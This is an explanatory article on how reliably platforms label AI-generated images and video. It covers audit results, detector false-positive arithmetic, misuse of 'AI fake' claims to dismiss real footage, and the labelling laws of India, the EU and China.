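Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how reliably platforms label AI content. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55% of the test posts on its platform.

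When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Whether a post got a label depended on the tool, the device used for the upload and the platform, so much of this failure had nothing to do with the difficulty of recognising fakes. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. But Meta apparently did not attach Content Credentials to what people made on its own AI site. Indicator was not trying to hide anything, so someone determined to deceive would presumably have got even fewer labels.

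AI Forensics, a European research group, looked instead at what other people had posted. About half of the content with AI imagery it found in TikTok's search results was labeled. On Instagram, it found only 13 such posts, of which three (23%) were labeled.

All these audits count missing labels. Indicator posted only AI-generated files, so its results cannot show how often platforms label real photographs as AI-generated.

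A moderator could also try the detectors that AI companies offer for their own output. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 companies large enough to fall under a new Californian law requiring such tools. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

### Synthetic does not mean unlawful

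Suppose people upload a million items to a platform in a day. AI made 100,000 of them, of which 1,000 are unlawful and the rest are advertisements, jokes, holiday cards and the like. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic items, lawful or not, and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 135,000 items, of which two-thirds are synthetic but only about 900 are unlawful. If the platform removed everything flagged, more than 99% of the removals would be wrong.

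A better detector hardly changes this. The second column below uses the rates of the best model tested by Yu and colleagues, although that model would probably perform differently on ordinary uploads. None of the three columns accounts for genuine items that are unlawful for other reasons.

| | 90% caught, 5% wrongly flagged | 60% caught, 1.57% wrongly flagged | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
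| Synthetic items flagged | 90,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Genuine items flagged | 45,000 | 14,130 | 0 |
| Unlawful items among those flagged | 900 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Wrong removals if the platform deletes every flagged item | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

Even the perfect detector would lead to 99,000 wrongful removals, because it identifies only how a picture was made. Legality usually depends on what the picture shows, whether the person in it agreed, or whether it is likely to deceive. At the pace assumed earlier, 30 items an hour, human review of all 135,000 flagged items would take more than 560 people working eight hours each. A platform would first have to narrow down the items, for example by looking for nudity or waiting for a complaint.

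Sometimes, though, the right decision depends on whether a recording is real. If a minister complains that a video of him accepting a bribe is an AI fake, the video is either an impersonation or important news. A detector that wrongly flagged a genuine video as AI-generated would help the minister suppress evidence of the bribe.

### A wrong label and a wrong removal

When a platform mistakenly labels a genuine video as AI-generated, viewers can still compare it with other footage, the person who posted it can object, and the platform can correct the label. If the platform wrongly removes the video instead, other people can check it only if somebody kept a copy.

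But a labelling rule applies to far more items than a removal rule. In the example above, labelling everything the first detector flags would mislabel 45,000 genuine uploads a day. If a wrong removal does as much harm as 100 wrong labels, those labels would do as much harm as 450 wrong removals a day.

Some of those labels would do serious damage. In late December 2025, somebody used AI to sharpen an image from a blurry video of a protester facing security forces in Tehran. The Iranian government pointed to the visible traces of AI and dismissed the scene as a fabrication, although independent fact-checkers had verified it. Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos (2026) use this case in *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* to argue that a yes-or-no label for AI use is misleading. A label saying AI was involved would have been accurate but would have supported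 the government's false claim. A record of what the tool changed would have been much more useful.

Something similar happened to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who posted a video of himself in a café to refute rumours of his death. People ran it through Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and cited the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background probably caused the result. The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) explains that researchers call the dismissal of authentic material as fake the "liar's dividend".

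The wording of a label can reduce the damage from mislabeling. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" tag with "AI Info" after users protested that the original appeared on pictures with only minor edits, according to BasisPoint Insight's *India's Proposed AI Labelling Rules Won't Stop Deepfakes*. The new tag doesn't imply that a picture was fabricated, but it also gives viewers less information.

### What a short deadline leaves out

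Software can read a file's metadata, look for a watermark and run a classifier within seconds, so even a two-hour limit leaves time for these checks. Catching the software's mistakes takes longer, because a reviewer may need to find an earlier version of the picture, ask the uploader for the original camera file, or consult somebody who knows the place and speaks the language. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP use detection tools but supplement them with other evidence because the tools make errors.

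Checking an image with a second detection tool is quick but unreliable. In the NewsGuard test, at least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. Yu and colleagues added an image classifier to a general-purpose model and flagged an image whenever either one did. This improved the overall result in only 35 of 80 combinations, because the extra false alarms often cancelled out the extra fakes caught. Agreement between detectors isn't proof either, since most detectors of every type missed the same 96 fakes.

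India's two-hour limit covers impersonation, so if the minister's complaint arrives at 11 p.m., the platform may have only a classifier's score to go on by 1 a.m. With two days, it could contact the uploader and compare the video with other recordings of the same meeting. Even that may not be enough, because a subtle edit sometimes comes to light only when a reporter finds the original days later. But if the video is fake and people vote the next morning, a decision after two days would come too late to help the minister.

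A law could allow the platform to mark the video as disputed while it investigates. That would suit a political recording better than an intimate image, which harms the person shown whether or not viewers believe it is real.

### The dispute over India's approach

WITNESS (2025) asked India to drop automated verification from the draft rules, arguing that "AI detection is not an exact science". The government kept the verification duty, but it limited the rules to pictures and sound, exempted routine editing and dropped a requirement that visible labels cover 10% of the content.

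In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), WITNESS accepts short deadlines for child sexual abuse material and intimate images, where each additional view harms an identifiable person. It objects to applying the same deadlines to defamation or political speech. It would limit filtering before publication to categories such as known child abuse material, and it wants rules on consent, database security and bias in place before such filtering extends to intimate images.

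WITNESS also objects that the rules give users no way to appeal when a platform mistakenly blocks their synthetic content. Alimardani and colleagues, who work for WITNESS, add that unequal penalties and unreliable detectors make it rational for platforms to systematically remove too much.

The test results support WITNESS's doubts about the tools, but the legal risk may be smaller than its staff suggest. They write that India is the first country to make platforms' legal protection depend on whether their detection works. According to Hogan Lovells, the rules require "reasonable and proportionate" technical measures and penalise a large platform that knowingly permits violations or fails to act on them. A company that used a decent detector and missed a convincing fake would have a good defence, though its lawyers might not want to rely on it in court.

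There is also a serious case for requiring detection. The Indian government cited fabricated videos that had influenced elections, fraudulent audio used in financial crimes and fake images that ruined reputations, according to DeepStrat's *India's Draft SGI Rules*. People who commit such fraud won't declare that their content is synthetic. If platforms never check, only honest users' content will be labelled, and viewers may come to trust anything without a label.

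Voluntary promises have not been enough. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that its March audit showed the companies' commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The same month, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, urged Meta to invest in stronger detection tools. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at Berkeley, told Vyas and Davis that watermarking does not have to be perfect, because catching even 90% of cases would be "a great leap from 0".

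Most of this evidence supports a narrower duty than India's. Barrington discussed watermarks, and the audits mainly found that platforms failed to read or display marks already in the file. A law could require platforms to preserve and show those marks without requiring them to guess about unmarked files. It would still miss careful fraudsters. In those cases, platforms could use a classifier's score as a reason to have a person review the post.

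India's rules require permanent metadata in synthetic content, but WITNESS objects that the identifier in this metadata points to the platform's system and does not record what the AI changed. The rules also don't specify a common standard, so one company may be unable to read another's data.

### Labelling duties in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on those who make or use the AI system. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generators have had to mark the output in machine-readable form, and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake have had to disclose it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land (2026).

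Under the AI Act, a private person who posts a deepfake for non-professional reasons does not have to disclose it, and satire and art face lighter rules. The EBU therefore overstates the Act when it describes a duty to label all AI-generated content in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make clear that platforms that merely host other people's AI content fall outside these duties. The Commission only encourages them to preserve the marks. The Act therefore gives a host no reason to scan uploads with a classifier, let alone to delete what the classifier flags.

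Disclosure must be in place when people first see the content, but whoever must meet this deadline already knows how the file was made and so doesn't need a detector. The obvious weakness is that a private user can make a fake with a tool that doesn't comply with the law.

About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Indicator counts 82 signatories to the section in which companies agree to build a detector for their own output.

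China acted earlier, with rules on "deep synthesis" in force since January 2023. Labelling measures with a mandatory national technical standard followed in September 2025. Alimardani and colleagues report that the duties fall on AI services as well as on the platforms that distribute the content. They consider this better designed than India's system because platforms can look for a mark that the AI service had to add in a known format.

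They also see a danger in it, because Chinese law requires users to register under their real names and services to keep logs. The data that identifies a file as synthetic can therefore lead the authorities to the person who made it. C2PA's format can work without personal details, and WITNESS wants that to be the default. Otherwise, somebody who uses AI to sharpen or subtitle footage of a protest would have good reason to strip out the record that could show the footage is real.
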